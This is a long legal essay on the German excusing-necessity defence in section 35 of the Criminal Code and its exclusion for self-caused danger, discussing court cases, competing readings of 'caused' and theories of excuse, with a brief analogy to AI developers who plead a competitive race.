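# Self-caused danger and excusing necessity in German and other civil-law systems, and what they offer for judging AI developers

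## When German law excuses a wrong done to escape danger

Excusing necessity (*entschuldigender Notstand*) is a defence in section 35 of the German Criminal Code for a person who commits an offence to escape a danger to life, limb or liberty. The act is still wrongful, but the court does not blame the person for it and acquits. Under an exception in the same section, the self-caused danger exclusion, a person who caused the danger can lose the defence.

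Law teachers in Germany often introduce the defence with a puzzle named after the ancient Greek philosopher Carneades. Two people survive a shipwreck and swim to a plank that will hold only one. One pushes the other off, and the other drowns. The survivor later stands trial for the killing.

### A wrongful act without blame

A German criminal court works through such a case in three steps. It checks whether the conduct fits the statutory description of an offence, then whether it was wrongful, and then whether the person was culpable. Culpability (*Schuld*) means guilt in the sense of deserving blame. Pushing someone off a plank to drown is an intentional killing, so it fits the description of an offence. Wrongfulness is harder to settle, because the law permits some acts that fit such a description. Self-defence is the familiar example, but it doesn't apply here because the drowned castaway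 had attacked nobody.

The remaining defence is justifying necessity under section 34, which makes an act that averts a danger lawful if the interest it protects "substantially outweighs" the interest it harms. German doctrine gives every human life the same rank and does not add lives up, so the survivor, who took one life to save one, acted wrongfully. The same would be true of someone who saved five people by drowning a sixth.

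The remaining step is culpability, where section 35 lets the survivor go free. In *Der verantwortungsausschließende Notstand und verwandte Fälle (Teil 1)*, lecture notes from the University of Freiburg, Hefendehl teaches students to consider an excuse only after ruling out a justification. The usual ground for the excuse is that someone facing death or serious injury is under such extraordinary pressure that nobody can fairly demand that they obey the law.

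Whether an acquittal rests on a justification or an excuse makes a large difference to the victim. A justified act is lawful, so the victim must tolerate it. *Tracing the Permission to Act in Necessity in the Germanic Tradition* (Messner-Kreuzbauer, 2024) gives the textbook example of a hiker who breaks into a cabin to save herself. The owner may claim compensation but may not keep her out. An excused act remains unlawful, so the victim has no duty to tolerate it. The castaway on the plank may therefore fight off the attack, and a third person may help.

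Leite (2019), in *Notstand und Strafe*, explains the result by separating the rule addressed to citizens from the rule on punishment. Citizens still must not kill an innocent person, even in an emergency, but the state gives up the penalty for doing so. The survivor therefore never had a right to the plank and had to expect resistance, but does not face prison.

In the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Immanuel Kant argued that no criminal law could deter a shipwrecked man from pushing another off a plank to save himself, because the threat of a death sentence that may never come is weaker than the fear of certain drowning. The deed was therefore, in the translation that Messner-Kreuzbauer gives, "not to be judged inculpable (inculpabile) but only unpunishable (inpunibile)". Kant's German words are *unsträflich* and *unstrafbar*, and he complained that jurists had confused freedom from punishment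 with lawfulness. Modern German law also treats the act as unlawful, but section 35 removes the blame as well as the penalty.

Kant's argument also fits badly with his own theory of punishment, in which the effectiveness of a penalty is irrelevant. A generation earlier, Gottfried Achenwall, whose textbook on natural law was a basis for Kant's lectures, had come closer to the present code. He thought that the victim of an act of necessity could resist and demand compensation, but that the person who committed the wrong was not culpable. Messner-Kreuzbauer counts this among several precursors of the modern distinction and warns against overstating the similarity.

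### What section 35 requires

Under the first sentence of section 35(1), a person who commits an unlawful act to avert a "present danger to life, limb or liberty" from "themselves, a relative or close person" "acts without guilt" if the danger "cannot otherwise be averted". These quotations come from the English text of the Federal Ministry of Justice's *German Criminal Code*.

Most of the conditions came up in a case before the Federal Court of Justice (*Bundesgerichtshof*, or BGH), Germany's highest criminal court. The defendant in BGH (2003) had shot her husband with his own revolver while he slept. He had beaten her for about fifteen years, once until she lost consciousness, and had recently begun to hit their two daughters. The regional court in Hechingen convicted her of murder but found exceptional circumstances and sentenced her to nine years instead of the usual life sentence. The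 BGH overturned the conviction because the regional court had not considered section 35, and sent the case back for a new trial.

Justifying necessity could not have helped the wife, so the outcome depended on whether she was excused. Her and her daughters' physical safety did not outweigh the husband's life, and the BGH added that this would have been true even if the wife or a daughter had been in acute danger of death.

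**Present danger.** A sleeping man is not attacking anyone, which rules out self-defence, but he can still pose a danger. The BGH defines danger as a situation in which the facts make harm likely, and treats it as present once protective steps must begin immediately to be sure of preventing the harm. This includes a lasting danger (*Dauergefahr*), which can turn into harm at any moment, even if the harm may still be some time off. The husband had once punched his wife in the face in the middle of the night over a jealous dream. The court thought he was likely to be violent again as soon as he woke, so it considered a present danger probable.

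Section 35 excuses a wrong only if it was done to avert a danger to life, limb or liberty. Hefendehl reads "limb" as bodily integrity and "liberty" as the physical freedom to move about. Freedom to make one's own decisions does not count, and neither do trivial threats to the listed interests. Heinrich (2025), a teaching sheet from Tübingen, expressly excludes property, financial assets and a person's general freedom of action. Section 35 therefore does not excuse a business owner who breaks the law to escape financial ruin, even if the owner mistakenly believes that a threat to assets is enough.

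The danger must threaten the actor, a relative or a close person. The code's definition of "relative" includes parents and children, spouses, siblings, in-laws and foster families, and it still covers a spouse after the marriage has ended. Who counts as a "close person" is less clear. Hefendehl looks for a relationship meant to last, with the kind of solidarity that people normally feel towards family, so that a danger to the other person creates similar pressure. A good friend can qualify, but someone who is only a colleague does not, and neither does a stranger.

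The act must be able to avert the danger, and the person must choose the least harmful of equally effective means. They need not rely on a doubtful remedy, but they may not choose one simply because it is easiest. Kunovic, Wache and Degen, who teach a Freiburg study group, tell students that a person must first get out of the way if possible, and must turn to the state for help. They state this requirement for section 34 and apply it to section 35 as well.

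The wife's case was weakest on this condition. She could have moved out with her daughters, gone to a women's shelter or called the police. The BGH would disregard those options only if concrete facts made their effectiveness doubtful from the outset, for instance because the authorities had known of the violence before and failed to stop it. She did have reasons to think she was trapped. She had spent four weeks in a shelter in 1988 and gone back when her husband promised to change. Afterwards he threatened to hurt the girls if she left, and told her that his friends in motorcycle gangs could find her even if he went to prison. The court left it to the new trial to decide how seriously to take these threats, but thought it rather unlikely that she had no effective alternative. It held that a family can normally avert the danger from a violent member by seeking outside help. The legal scholar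 Harro Otto, whom Hefendehl cites, doubted that the available help was as effective as the court supposed.

A person can also be wrong about the alternatives. Under section 35(2), someone who mistakenly believes in facts that would excuse them is not punished if the mistake was unavoidable. If it was avoidable, they are punished, but the court must reduce the penalty. The BGH told the new trial court to ask whether the wife had conscientiously examined the possible ways out. It called for a strict standard because a life was at stake, and said that a long time to reflect before the act would count against her.

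**Intent to rescue.** *Übersicht*, a summary of section 35 by Kunovic, Wache and Degen, reports that almost everyone agrees the person must act in order to avert the danger. Knowing that the danger exists is not enough. Hefendehl adds that averting it need not be the only motive, so someone who also hopes to gain from the act can still have the excuse.

The danger can come from a person who threatens someone to make them commit a wrong. German scholars call this *Nötigungsnotstand*, necessity through coercion, and they disagree about whether it justifies the act under section 34 or only excuses it under section 35. If A threatens to kill B unless B kills C's dog, some scholars would justify B's act under section 34, because B needs protection as much as someone caught in a storm does. Others object that B has taken the wrongdoer's side, and that justifying the act would deprive C of the right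 to resist. Hefendehl considers the first objection circular, because whether B has sided with the wrongdoer depends on which defence applies. The second is harder to dismiss. A compromise in the literature applies section 34 to lesser harms and section 35 to grave ones. Under this approach, if A orders B to put C in hospital with a baseball bat, C may fight back and B can at most be excused.

The first sentence of section 35(1) does not require the good to outweigh the harm. Leite gives the example of a father who can save his son only by killing an uninvolved person. The father has an excuse, and in principle he would have one even if he had to kill several. The rule does not require panic either, so it also covers a choice made calmly. The father's judgement may be sound. The defence therefore differs from the rules for children under 14 and people with severe mental disorders, who escape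 blame because they lack a capacity that blame presupposes. Leite calls the breadth of the rule disquieting, which is understandable, since the state will not punish someone who kills an innocent person to save another.

### When a person has to accept the danger

Under the second sentence of section 35(1), a person loses the excuse to the extent that they "could be expected, under the circumstances, to accept the danger". This is the test of reasonable expectation (*Zumutbarkeit*). The provision names two situations in which a court may expect this: the offender caused the danger, or stood in a "special legal relationship".

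German teachers often illustrate self-caused danger with another example at sea. A sailor recklessly sets out without a life jacket, and the boat capsizes. The sailor is not excused if he saves himself by tearing the life jacket off a companion. According to Hefendehl, most scholars hold that physically causing the danger is not enough to rule out the excuse and that some fault is also required, though they disagree about what kind. The exception for self-caused danger did not apply in the case of the violent husband, because the BGH held that the wife had not caused the danger merely by staying with him for years despite the beatings.

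The special legal relationship concerns people who owe the public a duty to face certain dangers, normally because of their job. Soldiers, police officers and firefighters are the standard examples. A firefighter who refuses to enter a burning building for fear of smoke cannot simply plead section 35, because she chose the job knowing it would involve such dangers, and other people rely on her. A doctor has to accept some risk of infection, and a mountain guide has to accept the ordinary dangers of the mountains.

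The duty covers only the dangers typical of the work, and only while the person is doing that work. Hefendehl's mountain guide no longer has to bear the risk if the group breaks the agreed rules or has lied about its climbing experience. Nobody has to accept certain or almost certain death. Not every legal relationship creates such a duty. For example, the BGH held that the marriage did not oblige the wife to put up with further violence.

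A court may still reduce the penalty of someone who loses the excuse because they caused the danger, such as a reckless sailor. But the code rules out this reduction for someone who had to accept the danger because of a special legal relationship, such as a firefighter.

How strictly self-causation bars the defence depends on the words "in particular" (*namentlich*), which introduce the two situations. Kunovic and colleagues classify these situations as standard examples (*Regelbeispiele*) beside a general clause on reasonable expectation. On this reading, having caused the danger is a reason to expect someone to accept it, but the court must still conclude that this person could be expected to do so in these circumstances before denying the defence. A legislature that wanted an automatic bar could have denied the defence to anyone who caused the danger, but the German legislature chose more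 open wording.

The limits on a firefighter's duty support this reading. Although she stands in a special legal relationship, she does not have to walk into certain death. If there is room for judgement in her case, it would be odd to rule it out for someone who caused the danger.

The words "in particular" can also work against defendants, because they let courts apply the general test to situations that the sentence does not name. Hefendehl includes people with a duty to protect a specific individual, such as parents with a child, and people who face a lawful act of self-defence. An attacker cannot claim an excuse for injuring a bystander to escape the victim's justified blow.

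Under the second sentence, a person may also have to accept a danger if escaping it would do far greater harm to someone else, so maiming a stranger to avoid a broken wrist would probably not be excused. Some scholars require the victim's interests to be substantially weightier, while others require a "gross" or "obvious" disproportion. The second sentence therefore involves some weighing of harms, even though Leite is right that the section contains no express balancing clause.

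### The contrast with section 34

Section 34 is broader than section 35 in nearly every respect. It protects honour, property and any other legal interest as well as life, limb and liberty, and it allows a person to rescue anybody. But the act must pass a balancing test, which killing an innocent person cannot do, so the section does not help the castaways. The act must also be an "adequate means" of averting the danger. Heinrich (2025), in a companion sheet on justifying necessity, illustrates this condition with blood donation, where a seriously ill patient's need does not oblige anyone else to give blood. The section dates from 1975, but the Imperial Court had already recognised an unwritten form of the defence in a 1927 case about abortion.

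Section 34 has no equivalent of the exclusion for self-caused danger, but the person's earlier conduct can still matter. In Heinrich's view, a danger is still a danger if the person is to blame for it, but contributory fault enters the weighing of interests, along with factors such as the chance of a successful rescue and whether the damage is replaceable. A teaching overview from Universität Trier instead lists blameworthy causation among the reasons for finding that an act was not an adequate means. According to the overview, some lawyers see no independent role for the adequate-means condition, so the disagreement may affect the order of the analysis more than the verdict.

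It makes sense that fault matters less in justification. A hiker who ignored the weather forecast is at fault, but her life is still worth more than a cabin door, and the owner should let her in. Under section 35, the court has already found the act wrongful and is deciding whether to blame the person who did it. How that person got into danger is much harder to ignore when deciding blame.

The same difficulty arises in an AI race, in which developers build more capable AI faster than they think is safe because they expect rivals to do the same. The race excuse is a developer's claim that it deserves no blame for dangerous development because rivals left it no acceptable alternative. Section 35 might bear on that claim because it has a worked-out rule for people who plead an emergency they helped to create, and a developer that joined the race early may be in that position.

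## What it means to have "caused the danger"

A sailor who leaves his life jacket ashore and then tears one off his companion clearly caused the danger himself. Most people who end up in danger contributed to it less obviously, for instance by marrying someone violent or borrowing from the wrong lender. Whether they can lose the excuse depends first on what "caused" means, which the code does not define.

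The German code's phrase, *selbst verursacht* ("caused by oneself"), dates from a reform that took effect on 1 January 1975. Before then, the code used a word for fault, and only in one of its two rules on emergencies.

### From fault to causation

The criminal code of 1871 had a general rule on emergencies and a separate rule on threats. The general rule, section 54, covered people who committed an offence to save themselves or a relative from a present danger to life or limb, but only if the emergency was *unverschuldet*, meaning they were not at fault for it. Section 52 covered people whom someone else had forced to act, either by "irresistible force" or by a threat. The threat had to carry a present danger to their own or a relative's life or limb that could not be averted in any other way. Hirsch's (1985) *Nowe uregulowanie stanu wyższej konieczności w zachodnioniemieckim prawie karnym*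 reprints the German text of section 52, which contains no condition about fault.

Taken literally, sections 52 and 54 treated similar people differently. A man who carelessly set fire to his house and injured a neighbour as he fought his way out could not rely on section 54. But a man who joined a gang of robbers could rely on section 52 if the gang later threatened to kill him unless he took part in a robbery, because that section applied however he had come into their power. In practice the gap was probably narrower. Hirsch, a Cologne professor who lectured on the reform, reports that courts and scholars already applied a test of reasonable expectation under the old law, citing commentary on both sections.

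The special rule on threats lasted until the end of 1974, when the reform dropped it. Filgut (2003), in *Der Nötigungsnotstand als Rechtfertigungsgrund*, explains that lawyers have had to judge threats under the general rules on necessity ever since. Section 35 is more generous than the old rules in some respects, since it protects liberty as well as life and limb, and close persons as well as relatives. But its exclusion for self-caused danger makes no exception for threats, so the man in the gang is, at least on paper, worse off than he was before 1975.

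A special committee of the West German parliament settled the new wording. It considered a 1962 government draft and an alternative that fourteen professors of criminal law had published in 1966, both of which limited the excuse through a clause on reasonable expectation. *Zweiter Schriftlicher Bericht des Sonderausschusses für die Strafrechtsreform* (Müller-Emmert, Schlee and Diemer-Nicolaus, 1969), the committee's report, records a fear among legal scholars that judges would take this clause as permission to narrow the defence further than courts and scholars had done so far. The committee therefore moved the clause into a separate sentence, to make clear that refusing the excuse should be the exception. It added the two examples, self-caused danger and the special legal relationship, to show judges that only circumstances of similar weight could justify a refusal.

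The report explains the words "caused by oneself" in half a sentence. Only the conduct of the person who commits the offence counts, and causing the danger can rule out the excuse even without fault ("not only culpable causing", *nicht nur schuldhaftes Verursachen*). The committee had therefore chosen to drop the fault requirement of the old section 54. It did not explain what would be enough short of fault, and scholars have argued about that ever since.

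### Four readings of "caused"

German writers discuss four answers:

- Bare causation. The danger would not have arisen without something the person did earlier.
- Intentional or negligent creation of the conflict. The person brought about the situation on purpose, or through carelessness for which they were personally to blame.
- Breach of duty. The person's conduct fell short of an objective standard, and it was objectively foreseeable that an emergency would follow.
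- Entering danger without adequate reason. The person exposed themselves to a danger that could foreseeably lead to an emergency, and had no good enough reason for doing so.

The most natural reading of "caused" requires only causation, and the committee's remark does not exclude it. But Kunovic and colleagues report a consensus that causation alone is not enough. The main objection is that causes can be traced back without limit. The castaway on the plank helped to cause his own danger by boarding the ship, so on this reading even the standard example of an excused killing would be in doubt.

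Hirsch makes the same objection with the example of a witness whose truthful testimony would expose them to deadly revenge from the accused. The witness would cause the danger by telling the truth, so on the bare reading they could have no excuse for lying, although the law obliges witnesses to tell the truth. Hefendehl gives the more general reason that causing something is neutral as to blame, while an excuse is a decision about blame.

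The bare reading would avoid the worst results if causation only opened the inquiry, since a court would surely not expect the truthful witness to accept the danger. But nearly everyone in danger has contributed to it causally, so the example in the code would apply to almost everyone, and judges would have to rely on the open-ended clause that the committee had tried to contain. Bare causation also fits poorly with the special legal relationship, because someone who merely boarded a ship has not taken on a duty to face danger, as a firefighter has.

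The other three readings all require more than causation. Kunovic and colleagues list two current positions, one of which requires that the person created the conflict intentionally or negligently. Hefendehl's account of the majority view is close to that position, since he requires "blameworthy" causing and describes this as a kind of prior fault (*Vorverschulden*).

How far the negligence reading differs from the breach-of-duty reading depends on what negligence means. German criminal lawyers usually examine negligence in two stages. They compare the conduct with what a careful person would have done in the same position, then ask whether the defendant was able to meet that standard. The breach-of-duty reading requires only the first stage. A sailor who ignores a storm warning because an illness has slowed his thinking falls short of the objective standard, but he may not be personally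 to blame. He could therefore lose the excuse on the breach-of-duty reading and keep it if negligence requires personal blame. For most healthy adults, the two readings will give the same result.

Hirsch states the breach-of-duty reading most carefully. In his view, the person must have acted contrary to a duty, meaning they were at least objectively careless. Merely causing the danger is not enough, though the person need not have caused it culpably. He cites works by Maurach and Zipf, Rudolphi, Lackner, and Jakobs for this position. A current study aid, Jura Online's *Entschuldigender Notstand (§ 35 StGB)*, gives the same reading and includes the condition that the emergency was objectively foreseeable.

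This reading also fits the committee's report best, because an objective breach of duty is more than causation but less than culpability. Requiring personal blame would bring back much of the fault condition that the committee had removed. The breach-of-duty reading also matches Hirsch's treatment of section 34, where earlier conduct counts against a person in the weighing of interests if it was contrary to duty. He derives this from the principle of *Ingerenz*, under which a person whose earlier wrongful act created a danger has a duty to avert the resulting harm.

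The remaining formula, entering danger without adequate reason, is the second of the two positions that Kunovic and colleagues list. They add "conduct objectively contrary to duty" in brackets, which suggests they see no difference between the two. Often there is none, because reasons already affect what a careful person would do. A woman who runs into a burning house to save a child has an adequate reason, and nobody would call her careless. If she runs back in for her stamp collection, she lacks an adequate reason and is also careless.

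The formulas diverge where no recognised standard of conduct exists. Courts can judge navigation and driving against rules and customs, but hardly any exist for choosing a spouse or a lender. For such choices, a court that asks about breach of duty may find no standard to apply, while a court that asks for an adequate reason has to judge how the person has led their life. The latter inquiry would be much more intrusive and would give judges the kind of freedom that worried the committee's critics.

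### What the person had to foresee

Every reading except bare causation depends on foresight, but writers differ on what the person must foresee. It may be only that they could end up in danger, or also that they would need to harm someone else to escape.

Hefendehl takes the stricter view. He writes that the law faults the person because they could have foreseen both the predicament and the need to interfere with other people's legal interests. The phrase "creation of the conflict" supports this view, because a conflict involves someone else's interests as well as one's own. Jura Online requires only that the emergency (*Notstandslage*) was foreseeable. Its outline of section 35 uses that term for a present danger to life, limb or liberty, and covers whether the person had another way out under a separate heading. Taken literally, then, its formula is satisfied if the danger alone was foreseeable.

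The difference would matter to a mountaineer who goes up a closed route alone in winter with too little equipment. It is easy to foresee that she may freeze. Caught in a storm, she meets another climber, whom she had no reason to expect, and takes his sleeping bag by force. He loses several fingers to frostbite. If foresight of the danger is enough, she caused it and may lose the excuse. On Hefendehl's account she probably keeps it, because she could not have foreseen that anyone else would be there. The sailor cannot argue this, because he knew when he left the harbour that the boat carried two people and one life jacket.

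Hefendehl's version has the better justification. The mountaineer is on trial for injuring another person, and until she met him she had been careless only with her own life. But his injury is just as bad whether or not she could have foreseen it, and someone who puts the victim first may think she should have borne a danger she had created so needlessly. The disagreement depends partly on why causing the danger should weaken an excuse.

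The formulas also leave open how likely the emergency must have been. Kunovic and colleagues write of a danger that "could" foreseeably lead to one, which is a low threshold. Every driver knows that a crash is possible, so if that were enough, ordinary driving would count as causing the danger, and the test would again be close to bare causation. Requiring careless conduct prevents this, because a court can find that a careful driver committed no breach before it asks what was foreseeable.

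### The sailor, the driver and the borrower

Three cases show how much depends on the choice of reading. The first is the sailor from the textbooks. The second is a driver who keeps to the speed limit in a well-maintained car, swerves to avoid a deer and ends up in a canal. Only one window will open, and he pulls his passenger back so that he can get out first. The passenger drowns. The third is a borrower who takes a loan from people he knows to be violent. When he cannot repay it, they threaten to cripple him unless he beats up a man who has never had anything to do with them. We assume that the borrower has no other way out, and that all three would have an excuse if they had not caused the danger.

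| Reading | Sailor | Careful driver | Borrower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare causation | Caused it | Caused it | Caused it |
| Intentional or negligent creation of the conflict | Caused it | Did not cause it | Depends on what he could foresee |
| Breach of duty | Caused it | Did not cause it | Depends on what counts as a duty |
| No adequate reason | Caused it | Did not cause it | Depends on why he borrowed |

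Even where the table has "caused it", the court must still find that it could expect the person to accept the danger.

The sailor's case suggests that "duty", in the breach-of-duty reading, must include ordinary prudence about one's own safety, at least where other people will be within reach when things go wrong. The sailor mainly endangered himself by leaving his own life jacket ashore. If the reading required him to have broken a rule that protects other people, he might keep the excuse, yet Hefendehl uses his case as the standard example of someone who loses it. Hirsch's minimum of objective carelessness is wide enough to cover carelessness about one's own safety.

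The driver's case is the best argument against using bare causation as the test. He did nothing careless, yet the car would not be in the canal if he had stayed at home. The result changes if he was drunk or driving much too fast, because he would then have breached a duty and the crash would have been foreseeable. Hefendehl's view and a literal reading of Jura Online's formula may differ on whether he also had to foresee a struggle over the window.

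The borrower's case is harder to decide. Taking a loan breaks no law, and repaying late is normally a matter between the borrower and the lender. He would keep the excuse if "duty" meant only a legal duty, but the sailor's case showed that it means more than that, and a careful person does not borrow from people who collect their debts by violence. A court that accepted this would have to decide what he could foresee. He could foresee beatings, but perhaps not an order to beat up a stranger, unless he knew that these lenders used their debtors in this way. If he could not foresee the order, then on Hefendehl's account he could keep the excuse even though he had been foolish.

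Under the adequate-reason formula, the court would consider why the man borrowed the money. A man who borrowed to gamble would have a weaker claim to be excused than one who needed to pay for an operation and had tried every bank in town. This distinction has some moral appeal, but the victim may not see why the reason for the loan should matter.

The lenders' crime does not by itself stop the borrower from having caused the danger too. One could argue that the danger is their doing and not his because, unlike the dangers from the sea and the canal, it came from a free and criminal decision. But the code contains no such rule, and since 1975 it has covered threats and natural dangers in the same provision. The lenders' crime can still affect what the borrower had to foresee, because other people's crimes are often harder to predict than the weather.

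### The woman who stayed with a violent husband

The BGH addressed the word "caused" in the case of a woman who shot her violent husband in his sleep (BGHSt 48, 255). In the bare sense of the word, she had contributed to the danger several times. He began to slap her soon after they met in 1983, but she married him in 1986 and went back to him after her stay in a women's shelter. If she had decided differently either time, he would probably not have been a danger to her in 2001.

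The BGH held that merely staying with the violent spouse did not count as causing the danger, but it did not define what would count or mention the competing readings. The holding is incompatible with the bare-causation reading, or at least with treating bare causation as decisive. It fits well with the breach-of-duty reading, since nobody has a duty to leave a violent spouse.

The case is harder to reconcile with the adequate-reason formula. A court applying the formula strictly would have had to ask whether the wife had good reason to marry him, to go back in 1988 and to stay afterwards. She did have reasons, including his threats against their daughters, but the BGH did not examine them at this point. It apparently did not think a victim of violence needed to justify having stayed. That is sensible, because otherwise victims who had endured more violence would have more to explain.

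Her ability to leave did matter to the separate question of whether she had another way out. The court was strict on this, writing that courts should not set very high requirements for finding that one existed, particularly when a life is at stake.

### When the police could have helped

A court does not have to decide who caused the danger if it finds that the defendant could have averted it another way. In BGH (2023), case 3 StR 185/23, the defendant was an experienced cannabis grower who had advised the operators of a plantation on growing their plants to work off his brother-in-law's debts. One of the operators had said that the brother-in-law would be shot in the knee if the debts were not paid, and the trial court in Wuppertal found that the defendant took the threat seriously and was entitled to do so.

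The trial court convicted the defendant of aiding drug dealing without considering section 35. The federal prosecutor thought this was a legal error. The BGH disagreed and upheld the conviction, holding that the trial court had no reason to consider the excuse. The defendant could have reported the threat to the authorities and waited for them to act, and an attack on the brother-in-law was not imminent. The BGH cited its own decisions from 1993, 1996, 1998 and 2003 for the rule that official help available in time generally takes priority over committing an offence.

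The facts would have been a useful test of what "caused" means, although the debts belonged to a relative, not the defendant, which raises a further problem. The court did not need to decide either question.

The rule does not apply if official help is doubtful from the outset. In the wife's case, the BGH cited a 1979 decision on this point. As Hirsch describes it, an intruder had repeatedly entered a home at night and frightened the people inside. One of them eventually shot and wounded him, and the BGH acquitted under section 35. Hirsch thinks the court should have acquitted because the shooting was justified. Nobody suggested that the residents had caused the danger, so the exclusion did not prevent them from being excused.

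Threats from criminals usually leave some time to go to the police, so the excuse will fail at this stage for many people in the borrower's position. The exclusion for self-caused danger therefore matters most in sudden emergencies, such as a capsized boat, where there is no time to get help, and in cases of lasting danger where the authorities have already proved ineffective.

The rule that people in danger should seek official help first is hardest on those who got into danger by breaking the law, because calling the police may expose them too. The BGH dealt with this problem in 2021 in 1 StR 397/21, a self-defence case that did not interpret the exclusion in section 35. A man owed his cocaine dealer €700. The dealer added penalties and further demands, beat him and eventually wanted €8,000. The man got into the back of the dealer's car with a pistol. The dealer laughed at him and told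 him to shoot. After the dealer moved a hand towards him, the man shot him three times in the head.

The BGH found that the extortion was a continuing attack, but held that the killing was not a necessary defence because the man could have reported the dealer. In its view, he could have done so without revealing his own part in the drug deals. It also pointed to a procedural rule that lets prosecutors drop an offence that comes to light only because an extortion victim reported the extortion.

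Putzke, in *Tötung eines Erpressers*, finds this unrealistic. Once the dealer has been reported, he has nothing left to lose by naming his customer. The procedural rule applies only to less serious offences, which excludes possessing or dealing in larger quantities of drugs. Even where the rule applies, prosecutors may decide that the offence is too grave for them to drop the case, and a victim can hardly predict what they will do.

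The same objection applies to the rule under section 35 that a person must seek official help first. The cannabis grower in the 2023 case had helped to run an illegal plantation, so reporting the threat could easily have led the police to him. The BGH held that he could "readily" (*ohne Weiteres*) have gone to the authorities and did not discuss this risk. A person's criminal past can therefore make the excuse harder to obtain even if the court never applies the exclusion. The limits that scholars have built into the word "caused" do not apply here, since the court need not ask whether the emergency was foreseeable when the person first broke the law.

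### The comparison with provoked self-defence

German courts have said more about earlier misconduct in self-defence cases, where they must decide what someone who provoked an attack may do against it. The legislature considered both problems in the same reform. Müller-Emmert and colleagues explain that the committee restored the requirement that self-defence be *geboten*, roughly "called for", partly so that courts could refuse the defence to people who had provoked the attack.

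The BGH set out the limits in January 2019 in case 4 StR 456/18, which Putzke quotes at length. They become stricter as the provocation becomes worse:

- Someone who deliberately provokes an attack in order to injure the attacker under cover of self-defence generally has no right of self-defence at all.
- Someone who provokes an attack recklessly must get out of the way if possible, and may use a deadly weapon only after trying every purely protective measure.
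- Someone who provokes an attack under aggravating circumstances may have to forgo a safe and effective defence and risk a milder one that is less likely to work.

The court also held that conduct can have these effects only if it was unlawful, or at least socially and ethically objectionable, and closely connected in time and place to the attack. For example, insulting a man in a bar can limit how a person may defend himself if the man swings a bottle at him a minute later, but not if the attack comes months later.

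The BGH had taken a similar line in a blackmail case decided in February 2003. The court wrote that a person who has committed an offence against somebody else keeps a full right of self-defence against a blackmailer who exploits that offence, and does not have a "status of lesser right". Putzke uses this passage against the 2021 decision. He argues that if the victim's offences do not reduce the right of self-defence, they should not force the victim to rely on a less effective remedy either.

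Section 35 does not require closeness in time or place, and the committee's report does not mention such a requirement. For Putzke, the exclusion expresses the idea that blameworthy earlier conduct can count against a person, who must then bear the danger "up to certain limits". But he would restrict self-defence on this ground only where the person provoked the attack. So the same history can affect the two defences differently. If the violent lenders attack the borrower a year after the loan, he can defend himself without restriction, because the loan is too remote and was not a provocation. But if he beats up a stranger on their orders, he may lose his excuse because he took the loan.

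The difference is justified because self-defence harms the attacker, who is acting unlawfully and can stop. Someone who relies on section 35 has often harmed a person who had nothing to do with the danger, and that person's claim is no weaker because the careless act happened long ago. A sailor whose boat sinks in autumn because he failed to repair it in spring has no stronger case for being excused than one who forgot his life jacket that morning.

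Requiring foreseeability has some of the effect of a time limit, because the emergency is usually harder to foresee when more time and more independent decisions separate it from the earlier conduct. But the borrower may foresee on the day he signs exactly what will happen in a year, whereas the driver cannot foresee the deer that jumps out a second later.

The argument for requiring a closer link in time is stronger when the person harmed was also the source of the danger, as in the case of the violent husband. Such a case differs from self-defence only in that no attack was under way at the time. It would be strange if a quarrel the wife had started months earlier could have deprived her of an excuse for shooting him in his sleep when it could not have limited her defence against his fists. The BGH did not have to consider this, because the only allegation against her was that she had stayed.

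## Why causing the danger weakens the excuse, and what remains of it

The sailor who carelessly left his life jacket ashore fears drowning as much as a passenger whose ferry sinks through no fault of hers. Each will die within minutes unless they take somebody else's life jacket. If the law excuses the passenger because nobody can fairly demand that she obey it in such fear, it is hard to see why it should demand more of the sailor.

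Why causing the danger weakens the excuse depends on why section 35 excuses anyone, which German scholars dispute. Leite sets three tests for a theory of the excuse: it must explain the complicated structure of section 35, justify punishment to the offender and impunity to the victim, and distinguish the excuse from justifying necessity. The exclusion for self-caused danger makes the first two tests hard to meet, because the sailor can ask why he should go to prison when the ferry passenger would not.

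### Less wrong and less blame

Most German scholars say that two things are smaller than usual in an act of necessity, the wrong and the culpability. The first three steps below follow Hefendehl's summary of this view, and the fourth applies it to his idea that self-caused danger involves prior fault:

1. The act does less wrong than an ordinary offence, because it saves something of value and the person acts in order to rescue.
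2. The person is less to blame, because they break the law under extraordinary pressure and not out of hostility to it.
3. The blame that is left is too slight to deserve punishment.
4. A person who is at fault for the danger carries additional blame, which can make punishment deserved after all.

The theory explains well why a court may reduce the penalty after refusing the excuse. The sailor saved a life, his own, and acted under terrible pressure. His act is therefore less serious than an ordinary killing, even if it is too serious to go unpunished.

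The argument is weak at its fourth step. The sailor's life is worth as much as the passenger's, and he is under the same pressure, so the killing itself is no more wrongful or culpable in his case. The only difference is that he is to blame for carelessly leaving the life jacket ashore, yet the court will convict him of an intentional killing. Defenders of the majority view can reply that he could have foreseen in the harbour that he might have to take someone else's life jacket. That connects the two acts, but foreseeing that he might have to kill is much less than intending to.

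Leite objects more generally that section 35 also excuses people who act in cold blood, so the pressure in the second step cannot depend on what the person actually felt. The code also provides that the person acts "without guilt", whereas the majority view leaves some guilt that the state chooses to overlook. Leite criticises the idea of this remaining guilt and calls the appeal to the state's indulgence an empty assertion.

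### No need to punish

On the majority view, as Hefendehl states it, the pressure makes it impossible for the person to obey the law. Claus Roxin, the Munich professor who supervised Leite's thesis, disagrees. According to Hefendehl's summary of the textbook by Roxin and Luís Greco, a person in such an emergency could have endured the danger. They had a lawful alternative, however dreadful, so they can be blamed. But Roxin thinks the state must also need the punishment for prevention, for instance to deter others or to maintain public confidence in the law. Emergencies of this kind are so exceptional that the state normally has no such need, except in the cases covered by the second sentence of section 35(1).

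This works well for firefighters, because a society that divides up its work needs some people to withstand pressure that others may give in to.

The sailor has no such role, so prevention has to apply to him in some other way. Perhaps the threat of punishment can influence him earlier. Kant was probably right that no penalty deters a man who is about to drown, but a penalty might have affected what the same man decided to pack on the quay an hour earlier.

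The threat of punishment probably would not have changed the sailor's preparations much. For anyone who can foresee such an emergency, the risk of drowning is already a better reason to prepare than the fear of prison. If that risk did not persuade the sailor to bring a life jacket, the remote prospect of a trial for killing his companion would hardly have done so. Deterrence is a better argument for punishing a skipper who deliberately brings one life jacket for two because he is sure that he could overpower his passenger. He expects the passenger to bear the danger, so the risk of drowning does not restrain him, but a penalty might.

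A supporter of Roxin could appeal to public confidence instead. People might lose respect for the law if someone could create an emergency, kill another person to escape it and go unpunished. But they would lose respect because they thought he deserved punishment, so this argument depends on the majority view's judgement about blame.

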